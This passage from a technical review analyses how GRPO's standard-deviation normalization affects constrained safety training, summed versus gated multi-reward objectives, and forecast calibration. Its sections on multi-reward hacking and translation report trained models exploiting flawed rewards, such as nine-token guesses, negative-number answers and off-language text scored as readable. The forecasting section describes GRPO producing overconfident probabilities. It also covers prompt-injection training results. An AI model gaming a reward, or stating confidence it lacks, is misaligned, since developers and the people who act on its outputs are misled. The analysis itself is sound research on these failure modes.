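The two constructions differ most on the 7-billion-parameter model, where normalizing together produced answers less than half as long and 16 points less accurate than normalizing apart. Cancellation would have this effect. When a strong model answers a problem correctly in every attempt, as it often does, only length varies within the group, so the push toward shorter answers has full strength even if the weight on brevity is close to zero.

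Separate normalization was not enough without adaptive multipliers. GDPO also normalizes each reward separately, but it uses fixed weights. At the largest size, it reached 76.8%, with answers of 127 tokens.

PPO-Lagrangian matched Constrained GRPO at 7 billion parameters but fell far behind at 3 billion, where its answers were the longest even though the reward favored short ones. Girgis and colleagues state that the training runs met all the limits and that test performance shifted slightly. But PPO-Lagrangian's 64.2% is 26 points below its limit, and only 75.9% of its answers had a valid format. That run may have gone badly, but it's hard to tell because, as in the driving experiments, the runs weren't repeated with different seeds. These results are weak evidence about whether a critic helps to enforce a limit.

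### Four forms of the advantage under one safety budget

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) tests harmful requests more directly. Han trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts that combined text and images, some with a harmful request in the image. The run set limits of 10% each on harmful assistance and refusals of legitimate requests, and a frozen 4-billion-parameter model scored the responses. A different model then judged responses to 1,037 new adversarial prompts.

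On a harmful prompt, the reward is $1-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the scored probability that response $i$ gives harmful help. The penalty changes the total to $1-(1+\lambda)p_i$, but dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the factor $1+\lambda$. Han's objective is an extreme case because reward and cost depend on the same score, and harmful and benign prompts never share a group. In the runs below, the penalty used a corrected version of the score, so the factor cancelled only approximately.

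| Form of the advantage | Harm without limits | Harm with limits | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, divided by the group's standard deviation | 8.9% | 10.2% | 3 |
| Together, divided by the batch's standard deviation | 8.3% | 7.5% | 1 |
| Together, no division | 13.1% | 6.1% | 3 |
| Apart | 8.9% | 4.8% | 3 |

With standard GRPO, the multiplier on harm rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but harm was no lower than without a limit in any seed. Normalizing rewards and costs separately let the multiplier lower harm by 4.1 points. Omitting the division let it lower harm by 7.0 points, but from a higher starting point. The runs without division also moved the model only about half as far from its reference in KL divergence, so smaller updates over the 80 training steps could explain part of the remaining gap. Only the form without division, of the four, follows the original Lagrangian.

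Changing the advantage does not help much if the measured cost is wrong. Before correction, the scorer put the refusal rate on benign training prompts at 18% when the true rate was 2%. With this 16-point bias, the scored rate would exceed the 10% limit even if the model never refused a benign prompt, so the refusal multiplier kept rising and discouraged refusals that were not excessive. With the uncorrected scorer, normalizing rewards and costs separately reduced harm only from 8.9% to 7.6%. Han corrected the scorer with a few hundred labeled responses, applying the correction only to the penalty and to the comparison with the limit, which allowed separate normalization to reduce harm to 4.8%.

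### Other ways to keep the scale of a cost

Normalizing rewards and costs separately is one of several possible fixes. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, normalize the combined score but set a minimum standard deviation that grows with the size of the returns. A tiny difference in cost then stays small when everything else in the group is equal. They also subtract a second penalty for violations after normalizing, so its weight can't cancel. On a simulated hybrid car that had to finish a trip of 3,605 steps with its battery near a target charge, their method kept 75.4% of runs within the constraint on average, compared with 27.4% for PPO-Lagrangian. The two methods also differ in many other ways, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of the minimum alone.

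*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) replaces standardization with ranks in training caregiver agents. The method orders the scores in a group, gives tied responses the same middle rank, and rescales the ranks to lie between −1 and 1. The paper applies this to rewards that are mostly zero, where a single nonzero score would otherwise penalize all the tied ones. For a binary cost, the result has a simple form. If $n$ of $G$ responses violate the constraint, each violation gets

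$$\frac{G-n}{G-1}$$

This equals the leave-one-out value that RLOO would assign. Ranking a binary cost would therefore remove the extra weight on rare violations without reducing the multiplier's effect.

A method that only compares responses within a group can't learn from a group whose responses all score the same. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), which proposes a method for instructions with several requirements, points out that responses that all meet every requirement can get the same advantages as responses that all meet none. If all eight responses to a prompt are harmful, the measured cost pushes the multiplier up, but the prompt provides no gradient for it to scale.

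### Separate normalization in robot control

*SafeDojo* (2026) already applies this method to robot control, training a robot arm to move objects around obstacles while following written instructions. The system generates 16 attempts in a learned video simulator, predicts the task reward and the probability of contact for each, normalizes the two separately and combines them with a multiplier. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the limit is 0.2.

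On the benchmark's first level, SafeDojo's policy completed 53.3% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.0% for SafeVLA, an earlier constrained method. With obstacles in new places, the two were nearly equal, at 49.6% and 49.5%. On real robots, SafeDojo's policy completed 35 of 50 trials safely and SafeVLA's completed 18. But unlike SafeVLA, SafeDojo also learns in simulated video, and none of its ablations normalizes reward and cost together. The results therefore show that separate normalization can work in robot control, but not that it works better than joint normalization.

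The ablations do reveal how little the multiplier contributed in a short run. On one task, with a starting value of 0.3, the adaptive multiplier gave a safe success rate of 48%, and a fixed one gave 46%. The starting value mattered far more:

| Starting multiplier | Safe success |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 48% |
| 0.6 | 26% |

Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and each update changed the multiplier by 0.05 times the violation. Even with a predicted cost of 0.4, twice the limit, the multiplier would take ten updates to rise by 0.1. The starting multiplier therefore acted much like the hand-picked penalty weight that constrained training is meant to replace. With the chosen starting value of 0.2, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit, yet the arm still hit an obstacle in 28% of test episodes on that task.

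## Summed rewards in language models: GDPO, MO-GRPO and gated rewards

In many language-model runs, the developer scores each response for several things, such as correctness, format and length, and adds the scores with fixed weights, without a cost limit or multiplier. GRPO then divides the sum by its standard deviation, so these runs have the same shared denominator that caused problems in Constrained GRPO. This division can also give identical advantages to groups whose responses earned quite different rewards, as *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes.

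### Different rewards, same advantages

Suppose a model answers each question twice, and each answer can earn one point for being correct and one for following a required format. With two responses, the one with the higher total is always one standard deviation above the mean, however large its lead. GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) standardizes each reward within the group before adding the results. The table gives the advantage of response 2, and response 1 gets the same number with the opposite sign.

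| Response 1 earns | Response 2 earns | GRPO | No division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Format | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Nothing | Both | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Format | Both | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Format | Correctness | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, GDPO's advantage is 1 for correctness plus 1 for format. (Liu and colleagues compute the standard deviation with a divisor of $G-1$, which turns 1 into 0.707 and 2 into 1.414.) GDPO then divides all the advantages in a batch by the same standard deviation, which keeps them from growing with the number of rewards and leaves their ratios unchanged.

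In the first three rows, every method makes response 2 more likely, so the collapse only affects how much one question counts relative to the others in the batch. The GDPO column is exactly twice the "no division" column, because any 0-or-1 reward that differs between two responses has a standard deviation of 0.5. The example therefore supports dropping the division, as Dr. GRPO does, just as well as it supports GDPO.

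GDPO differs from both alternatives in larger groups. Liu and colleagues counted the distinct sets of advantages that each method can produce, and GDPO's lead grew as they added responses or rewards. But a method can produce more distinct values without producing more accurate ones. One of their examples is also wrong. In it, two of three responses earn only the first reward, and the third earns only the second. They state that GDPO gives nonzero advantages here, but the two standardized rewards are exact opposites, so they cancel when weighted equally.

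The methods do separate if one response earns nothing. Here, four responses can earn a point for correctness and a point for brevity:

| Response | Number in group | GRPO | No division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | 1 | 0.577 | 0.25 | 0.732 |
| Wrong and brief | 2 | 0.577 | 0.25 | 0.423 |
| Wrong and long | 1 | −1.732 | −0.75 | −1.577 |

GDPO favors the correct response because correctness varies less in this group than brevity does, with a standard deviation of 0.433 compared with 0.5. The developer weighted the two rewards equally, so this preference comes entirely from how often the responses earned each reward.

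Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, prove a general version for image captions with continuous scores. They show that if the other responses stay fixed, GRPO's advantage for a response depends only on the total of its rewards, and they regard this as lost information. However, if a developer really wants to maximize the total, two responses with the same total are equally good and should get equal advantages.

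### GDPO's experiments

Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. These are averages over five runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| | GRPO | No division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30.2% | 29.3% | 32.8% |
| Correct format | 76.3% | 0% | 80.7% |

In the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead over GRPO shrank to 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format. The failure of the method without division is more surprising, because it does as well as GDPO in the two-response example. It probably failed because the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. Without division, groups in which only format varies have little influence, so the cancellation that weakened control over safety costs in the previous section may have helped the developer here.

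The second task was mathematics, with one point for a correct answer and one for using at most 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models and tested each on five benchmarks. GDPO exceeded the length limit less often than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one.

Both methods reduced accuracy on AIME, the hardest benchmark. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 63.7% but exceeded the length limit in 71% of its answers. Its accuracy fell to 54.6% with GRPO and 56.9% with GDPO. Lowering the weight on length did little to restore the balance between accuracy and length. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, reducing that weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers were too long.

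Liu and colleagues then changed the reward so that only a correct answer could earn the point for length. The next table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME and the share of its answers that exceeded the length limit. Before training, its accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers were over the limit.

| Length reward | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
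| Only for a correct short answer | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |

Changing the algorithm raised accuracy by 2.9 or 4.4 points, and changing the reward raised it by 3.1 or 4.6, depending on whether the other change was also made. Only the model trained with both changes was more accurate than the untrained model. The new reward also let more answers exceed the length limit, so a developer who treated length as a strict requirement might prefer the old one.

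### MO-GRPO and CorrGRPO

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed standardizing each reward before adding them with equal weights, without GDPO's final batch step. They analyze the correlation between each reward and the advantage. If the rewards are unrelated and the group is large, this correlation under GRPO is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 therefore have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy mostly learns the second. Under MO-GRPO, both correlations are $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$.

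Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English to Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Text in other languages could wrongly score well on readability, so in a second set of runs they added a large penalty for text that wasn't Chinese. The table shows how often a 3-billion-parameter Llama model failed to write Chinese, and how often an AI judge preferred its translation to the untrained model's.

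| Method | Not Chinese | Preferred | Not Chinese, with penalty | Preferred, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.7% | 50.0% | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

With the flawed reward, whether the model still did its task depended on the algorithm, but the three algorithms gave similar results once the penalty closed the loophole.

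Another test, on translation into Japanese, helps explain why MO-GRPO worked. Ichihara and colleagues measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older data, and used these fixed numbers to rescale the rewards throughout training. This also prevented the hacking, although MO-GRPO did slightly better. They concluded that a reasonable reward scale matters more than normalizing within each group. Multiplying a reward by a fixed number changes the objective by any definition, so MO-GRPO seems to have worked mainly by changing the rewards' relative weights.

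Developers don't always want rewards to have equal influence. Ichihara and colleagues say, for example, that safety and style should not count equally. When they used MO-GRPO to train a Qwen model on two conflicting rewards, one for response quality and one for matching a reference length, both scores ended close to where they started.

CorrGRPO takes a different approach. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the weighted total $S_i$ and replace only its standard deviation:

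$$A_i=\frac{S_i-\bar S}{\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_l\operatorname{corr}(R_k,R_l)}}$$

The double sum runs over all pairs of rewards that vary within the group, including each reward paired with itself. For two unrelated rewards the denominator is $\sqrt2$, and for two that always rise and fall together it is 2, whatever their scales. If the only reward that varies has a weight of 0.01, the denominator is 1, so the weight no longer cancels and the advantages stay small. As with GRPO, the division doesn't change the direction of the update from a single group.

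The formula has a weakness that could matter for safety. If two rewards are perfectly opposed within a group, their correlations sum to zero. If the weights are unequal, the numerator isn't zero, so only a small constant in the denominator keeps the advantages finite.

Hu and colleagues also tested resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent reads. The agent earned one point for completing the user's task and one if the attack failed. On InjecAgent, a benchmark they didn't train on, attacks succeeded less often after CorrGRPO than after GRPO:

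| Model | GRPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.5% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 8.0% |

The results in AgentDojo, the training environment, were mixed. Attacks on the 3-billion-parameter model succeeded in 1.5% of test cases after CorrGRPO and in none after GRPO, but the CorrGRPO model completed 84% of tasks under attack and the GRPO model 67%. Both runs used the same rewards and weights, so the denominator alone may have changed a security result. The main experiments compare CorrGRPO with GRPO and, for coding, with GDPO, but not with Dr. GRPO, so they don't show whether the correlations help or whether removing the standard deviation would have been enough.

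### When one reward is easier to earn

All of these methods try to improve the way training handles several rewards. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, argue that adding the rewards can itself be the mistake. Their model has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity. Each is 0 or 1, and the policy chooses among three actions:

- The null action earns nothing.
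- The easy action always earns the auxiliary reward, and earns the primary reward as well with probability $j$.
- The hard action earns both rewards with probability $j$. Otherwise it earns only the primary reward, with probability $s$, or nothing.

With $j=0.1$ and $s=0.9$, the hard action is correct 91% of the time, yet the easy action has the higher average total:

| Action | Chance of primary reward | Chance of auxiliary reward | Average sum |
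|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Hard | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

The same holds for any symmetric rule $f$, meaning one whose value stays the same if the two rewards trade places. The easy action's advantage in average score is

$$(1-j)(1-s)\,\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big]$$

which is positive whenever $j$ and $s$ are below 1 and a single reward pays more than none. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then drives the probability of the easy action to 1 from any starting point, even if the policy begins by strongly favoring the hard one. The proof assumes that each update equals its average, without sampling noise. It pairs up the outcomes of the two actions so that both earn both rewards together. In the remaining cases, the easy action always earns one reward, while the hard action sometimes earns none. A response's GRPO advantage never falls when its own score rises, so the easy action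 has the higher average advantage.

Li and colleagues also simulated several algorithms, starting with probabilities of 0.5 for the null action, 0.05 for the easy one and 0.45 for the hard one:

| Algorithm | Updates until the easy action reaches 99% |
|---|---|
| MO-GRPO | 7,186 |
| GRPO | 10,235 |
| Exact policy gradient | 19,637 |
| Dr. GRPO | 22,445 |

Early in training, the hard action became more likely under GRPO, Dr. GRPO and the exact policy gradient, so a developer who stopped then would have seen only improvement. The exact gradient, which has no noise or normalization, still ends at the easy action because that is the best policy under the summed reward. A better gradient estimate can't fix this because the fault is in the objective.

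The algorithm still matters in two variations on this model. First, the theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, which never optimizes the plain sum. With $j=0.2$ and the same starting point, MO-GRPO stayed at the hard action, while the other three algorithms ended at the easy one. From a starting point less favorable to the hard action, MO-GRPO also ended at the easy one.

The other variation gives the auxiliary reward a smaller weight. If no response can earn both rewards, Dr. GRPO and the exact gradient select the hard action whenever the ratio of auxiliary to primary weight is below $s$. GRPO has a different threshold, which can depend on where training starts. From a policy that chooses the easy action 60% of the time, the largest safe ratios are:

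| Success rate of the hard action, $s$ | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Any below 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | None found, down to 0.001 |

On difficult prompts, many groups contain no correct response, and in those groups GRPO's division cancels the auxiliary weight. Reducing the weight on an easy reward is therefore much less reliable with GRPO than with Dr. GRPO. Li and colleagues tried unequal weights only with GRPO in their main language-model experiments, so those runs don't test this prediction.

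### Gated rewards in language models

To remove the incentive, Li and colleagues let a response earn the auxiliary reward only if it also earns the primary one. With primary reward $R_P$, auxiliary reward $R_A$ and weight $w$, the score is

$$R_P\,\frac{1+w R_A}{1+w}$$

With $w=1$, a correct and brief answer scores 1, a correct but long one 0.5, and a wrong one 0 whatever its length. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the scores are zero and training on that group no longer favors brevity. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO with this gate selects the hard action from any starting point, if that action can succeed.

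They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems in two settings. In one, the auxiliary reward went to answers shorter than 200 tokens. In the other, it went to negative final answers, which imitates a flawed grader because only about 5% of the problems have negative solutions. They measured pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct.

| Training | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: average tokens | Negative answers: pass@4 |
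|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Dr. GRPO, equal weights | 0.212 | 9 | 0.039 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| GRPO, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| GRPO, gated | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

With equal weights, the choice among GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MO-GRPO made almost no difference. All three produced a model that guessed in about nine tokens or answered nearly every problem with a negative number. Under the brevity reward, gating raised pass@4 from 0.220 to 0.581, about five points below training on correctness alone. Unequal weights prevented the collapse in only one of the two settings, and in neither on a smaller Qwen model.

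Programming gave similar results. With summed rewards, adding a reward for fast programs lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350, but with gated rewards pass@4 was 0.595.

One of the failed runs shows how much the order of training can matter. It used a learned weight on brevity, which fell to zero within about twenty steps of the model meeting its brevity target. The run then trained on correctness alone, like the run that reached 0.634, but finished at 0.222 with nine-token answers. Presumably, when the weight reached zero, the model had already stopped writing out the solutions that the correctness reward could have reinforced.

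A collapse can also come late in training, so a short test can miss it. With a 30-billion-parameter model and a reward for negative answers, the summed-reward run matched the correctness-only run for most of training, but its accuracy then fell to 4%, compared with 71% for the correctness-only run.

Some Llama runs did seem to depend on the algorithm, but chance can produce differences just as large. With a brevity reward, GRPO collapsed to bare guesses on the 3-billion-parameter model but not on the 8-billion-parameter one, while Dr. GRPO collapsed only on the larger model. Li and colleagues also tested a combination rule that collapsed on the larger model when the plain sum didn't, even though the two give exactly the same GRPO advantages.

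The gate is nearly the same as the conditional length reward that Liu and colleagues used. If a correct answer earns one point and a correct short answer earns a second, the total is $R_P(1+R_A)$. This is twice the gated score with $w=1$, and GRPO's division removes the factor of two. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives similar advice after four training runs with variants of GDPO failed to beat a baseline with gated rewards. One ran out of memory and another was unstable, so the runs are weak evidence against GDPO itself.

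Gating requires someone to decide which reward comes first. Li and colleagues automate this by training briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that moves the model least from its starting point, measured by KL divergence per token. This method selected the correctness reward in every setting they tested, but they warn that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward matches the true goal.

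Choosing which reward to make conditional on the other is harder when helpfulness and harmlessness both matter. If harmlessness earns credit only in helpful responses, a harmful but helpful answer scores 0.5 and a safe refusal scores zero. If helpfulness earns credit only in harmless responses, the refusal scores 0.5 and the harmful answer scores zero. These are different objectives, so the developer has to choose between them regardless of the algorithm.

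### Does normalization belong to the objective?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to turn on GDPO in TRL, a popular training library, by changing one trainer setting and leaving the reward functions and their weights as they are. Normalization therefore looks like part of the algorithm in the code, and two runs could list identical rewards and weights and differ only in this setting.

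Its effect on the best policy suggests otherwise. With one reward for correct answers, the function that GRPO maximizes always increases with the probability of success, as *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows, so on a single prompt GRPO still favors the policy that succeeds most often. With several 0-or-1 rewards, large groups and separate normalization, the arcsine function from the background section applies to each reward, and training maximizes the average over prompts of

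$$\sum_k w_k\cdot 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of earning reward $k$. This function can prefer a different policy from the plain sum even on one prompt. Suppose model A is brief 60% of the time and correct 60% of the time, while model B is always brief but correct only 15% of the time. With equal weights, A has the higher sum, 1.20 against 1.15. After separate normalization B comes out ahead, 3.94 against 3.54, and longer training would not reverse the preference.

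This function also explains how MO-GRPO could stay with the hard action in Li and colleagues' simulation. When $j$ is large enough, the function has a local peak at the hard action, even though its value is higher at the easy action.

Normalizing the summed reward is harder to classify. Two policies can have the same average total reward but different standard deviations, so across many prompts the GRPO update generally isn't the gradient of any fixed function. The normalization still changes how prompts trade off against one another, and therefore which policies training can converge to.

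Two methods share an objective, for practical purposes, if they would favor the same policies given exact gradients and unlimited time. Replacing REINFORCE's running average with RLOO's baseline keeps the objective the same because it changes only the noise. Normalizing each reward separately changes which policies are favored, so it in effect changes the objective, even though programmers implement it as part of the algorithm.

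Giving two learned rewards equal influence may still be closer to what the developer intended, because reward models have arbitrary scales and the raw sum of their scores isn't a considered tradeoff. Rates of harm, however, have a meaningful unit, and the extra weight that separate normalization gives to rare harms shrinks as they become more common. If the harmful share of responses to a prompt rises from 1% to 10% while the helpful share stays the same, each percentage point of harm loses about two-thirds of its weight relative to helpfulness.

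## Overconfident forecasts caused by GRPO's normalization

Forecasting gives a clearer test of normalization than training with several rewards, where developers can disagree about whether normalization improves or worsens the tradeoff between them. With a suitable reward, the best forecast is the true probability of the event. Bereket and Leskovec used such a reward to train models with PPO, RLOO, GRPO, and GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Only standard GRPO produced badly overconfident forecasts.

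Overconfidence becomes a safety problem when people or software act on a model's stated probabilities. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes using an agent's confidence to decide at each step whether to trust its next action, abstain or hand over to a human. Suppose an unnoticed failure is 20 times as bad as handing over. The agent should then hand over whenever its chance of failure exceeds 5%. An agent that reports 99% confidence on tasks where it succeeds 75% of the time would never hand them over, although it fails 25 times as often as it reports.

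### A reward whose best answer is the truth

Let $p$ be the true probability of an event and $q$ the model's forecast. Bereket and Leskovec's reward is the log-likelihood of what happened: $\log q$ if the event occurs and $\log(1-q)$ if it doesn't. The average reward is

$$p\log q+(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

Its slope, $p/q-(1-p)/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q=p$, so an honest forecast gets the highest expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Another example is the negative Brier score, which is minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0).

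A model is well calibrated if events that it considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from this. It sorts $n$ forecasts into bins, here ten, and compares the average forecast in each bin, $\bar q_b$, with the share of events that happened, $f_b$:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|f_b-\bar q_b\big|$$

For example, suppose 60 forecasts average 0.90 and 70% of those events happen, while 40 forecasts average 0.20 and 25% of those events happen. The ECE is $0.6\times0.20+0.4\times0.05=0.14$.

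A forecaster can have a low ECE without being useful. As Hathidara points out, a model that always predicts the overall success rate has an ECE near zero, even though it can't tell likely successes from likely failures. Bereket and Leskovec therefore also measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. They also measured accuracy, which depends only on whether each forecast was on the correct side of 0.5.

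### Four algorithms on the same reward

The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own rate of "yes" answers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The model was a simple table that learned, for each category, how often to give each of 99 forecasts from 0.01 to 0.99.

The second experiment used real biological data. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, predicted whether using CRISPR to lower one gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in human cells. The data covered about 2,000 genes and 50 patterns, with equal numbers of strong and weak effects. The model was tested on genes held out of training.

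| Measure | GRPO | GRPO without division | RLOO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data: ECE | 0.239 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Artificial data: AUROC | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Artificial data: accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| CRISPR: ECE | 0.292 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| CRISPR: AUROC | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| CRISPR: accuracy | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

On the artificial data, GRPO ended with a forecast of 0.99 for every category with a rate above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category with a rate below 0.5. Rates spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 average 0.75, which is 0.24 below the forecast of 0.99, and the low categories have the same gap in the other direction. This gap is almost exactly the measured ECE.

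Moving a forecast from 0.55 to 0.99 leaves it on the same side of 0.5, so accuracy did not reveal the overconfidence, and all four algorithms scored 0.75. AUROC did fall, because the model no longer distinguished a 55% chance from a 95% chance. But a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to avoid GRPO.

Clipping did not change GRPO's calibration error in Bereket and Leskovec's tests on artificial data. They compared one update per batch, where clipping has no effect, with ten updates per batch at clip limits of 0.2 and 0.001. GRPO's ECE was 0.239 in every case, while the other algorithms stayed between 0.002 and 0.008. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if the average unclipped update is zero at some policy, small clipped updates also leave that policy unchanged on average, because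 every probability ratio there equals 1. Clipping can still affect how varied a model's responses are during training.

The CRISPR result depends partly on when training stopped. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the other three algorithms at the step with the best validation reward, which was step 180 for all three. They also evaluated GRPO at step 180, to see where it would converge, although its validation reward had begun to fall early in training. A developer who stopped GRPO at its own peak might have gotten a less overconfident model. The problem was visible in the validation reward, which measured forecast quality, but not in accuracy.

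### Why the division favors confident forecasts

All the responses in a group answer the same question, and a single outcome determines all their rewards. GRPO's divisor therefore depends on that outcome. Let $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ be the mean and standard deviation of the rewards if the event happens, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ the same quantities if it doesn't. For large groups, Bereket and Leskovec show that GRPO's average advantage for forecast $q$ is approximately

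$$\frac{p\,\big(\log q-\mu_1\big)}{\sigma_1}+\frac{(1-p)\,\big(\log(1-q)-\mu_0\big)}{\sigma_0}$$

Without the divisors, this is the true advantage. Equal divisors would do no harm, but a model that leans toward "yes" has a larger $\sigma_0$ than $\sigma_1$, so the division shrinks the penalty for a confident error more than the gain for a confident success.

Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and a group contains two forecasts of 0.7 and two of 0.8. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.357 and −0.223. If it doesn't, they are −1.204 and −1.609. The advantage of the forecast of 0.8 is:

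| Algorithm | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without division | +0.067 | −0.203 | −0.014 |
| GRPO | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without the division, the penalty is three times the gain, so 0.8 scores worse than 0.7 on average. The division makes the penalty and the gain equal, so GRPO reinforces 0.8. With forecasts of 0.9 and 0.99, the penalty would be 24 times the gain before the division, but GRPO would still give 0.99 an average advantage of +0.40.

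The example generalizes to any group whose forecasts are close together. Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which a forecast exceeds the group average. After normalization, its advantage is about $+z$ if the event happens and $-z$ if it doesn't, so the average is

$$p\,z-(1-p)\,z=(2p-1)\,z$$

Whenever $p$ is above 0.5, GRPO reinforces the higher forecasts, however high they already are, so its forecasts kept rising to 0.99 instead of settling a little above the true probability. Replacing the log score with another smooth proper score would not help, because the formula no longer contains the logarithm. Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern numerically with the Brier score and expected it for strictly proper scores in general.

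The bias is weak at the start of training if the model's forecasts are widely spread. When they are spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are equal. Bereket and Leskovec calculated GRPO's advantages for a true probability of 0.7. The advantages were close to correct for an evenly spread policy, but they favored high forecasts too much once the policy had concentrated near 0.7, and they were even more distorted once it had become overconfident. A short trial run could therefore miss the problem.

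As in the background section's example, the model can't tell two kinds of question apart. Here, one kind is about events that will happen and the other is about events that won't. The best forecast balances the gains on one kind against the penalties on the other, and GRPO changes the sizes of both. In mathematics, a given answer always earns the same reward, so this particular problem doesn't arise.

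*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) had already warned that normalizing each question's rewards could dampen the effect of large errors and encourage overconfidence. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a related pattern outside forecasting, though it measured quality and diversity rather than calibration. Removing the division improved results when the reward was a noisy score from a learned model, but had little effect when the reward was sparse and noise-free.

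### Questions with more than two outcomes

With several possible outcomes, the division can distort forecasts in other directions. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to any number of outcomes. Let $p_k$ be the true probability of outcome $k$, given the evidence the model has, and $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of the model's scores if $k$ happens. In the limit of large groups, GRPO's update pushes the model toward

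$$\tilde p_k=\frac{p_k/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j p_j/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero. This target equals the truth only if all the standard deviations are equal. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and ignore $\epsilon$:

| Standard deviations | Target | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | None |
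| 1, 2, 4 | 0.71, 0.21, 0.07 | Sharper |
| 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.38, 0.31, 0.31 | Flatter |
| 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.38, 0.46, 0.15 | A different favorite |

Ye and colleagues prove that the target is at least as sharp as the true distribution whenever likelier outcomes have smaller standard deviations. With two outcomes and closely grouped forecasts, this leads to the runaway process described above. If the true probability is 0.7 and the forecasts are near 0.7, the target is about 0.84. Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the target rises to about 0.93.

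The formula describes the direction of one update for a fixed policy and fixed evidence, so it doesn't determine where training ends. To test the effect, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, as an agent that searched news articles and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. They ran GRPO with and without the division for each of two rewards, the Brier score and the log score. The table gives test results after 39 steps. Lower is better for the Brier score, which here ranges from 0 to 2, and higher is better for the log score.

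| Training reward | Brier score: GRPO | Without division | Log score: GRPO | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | −2.005 | −1.515 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | −2.127 | −1.542 |

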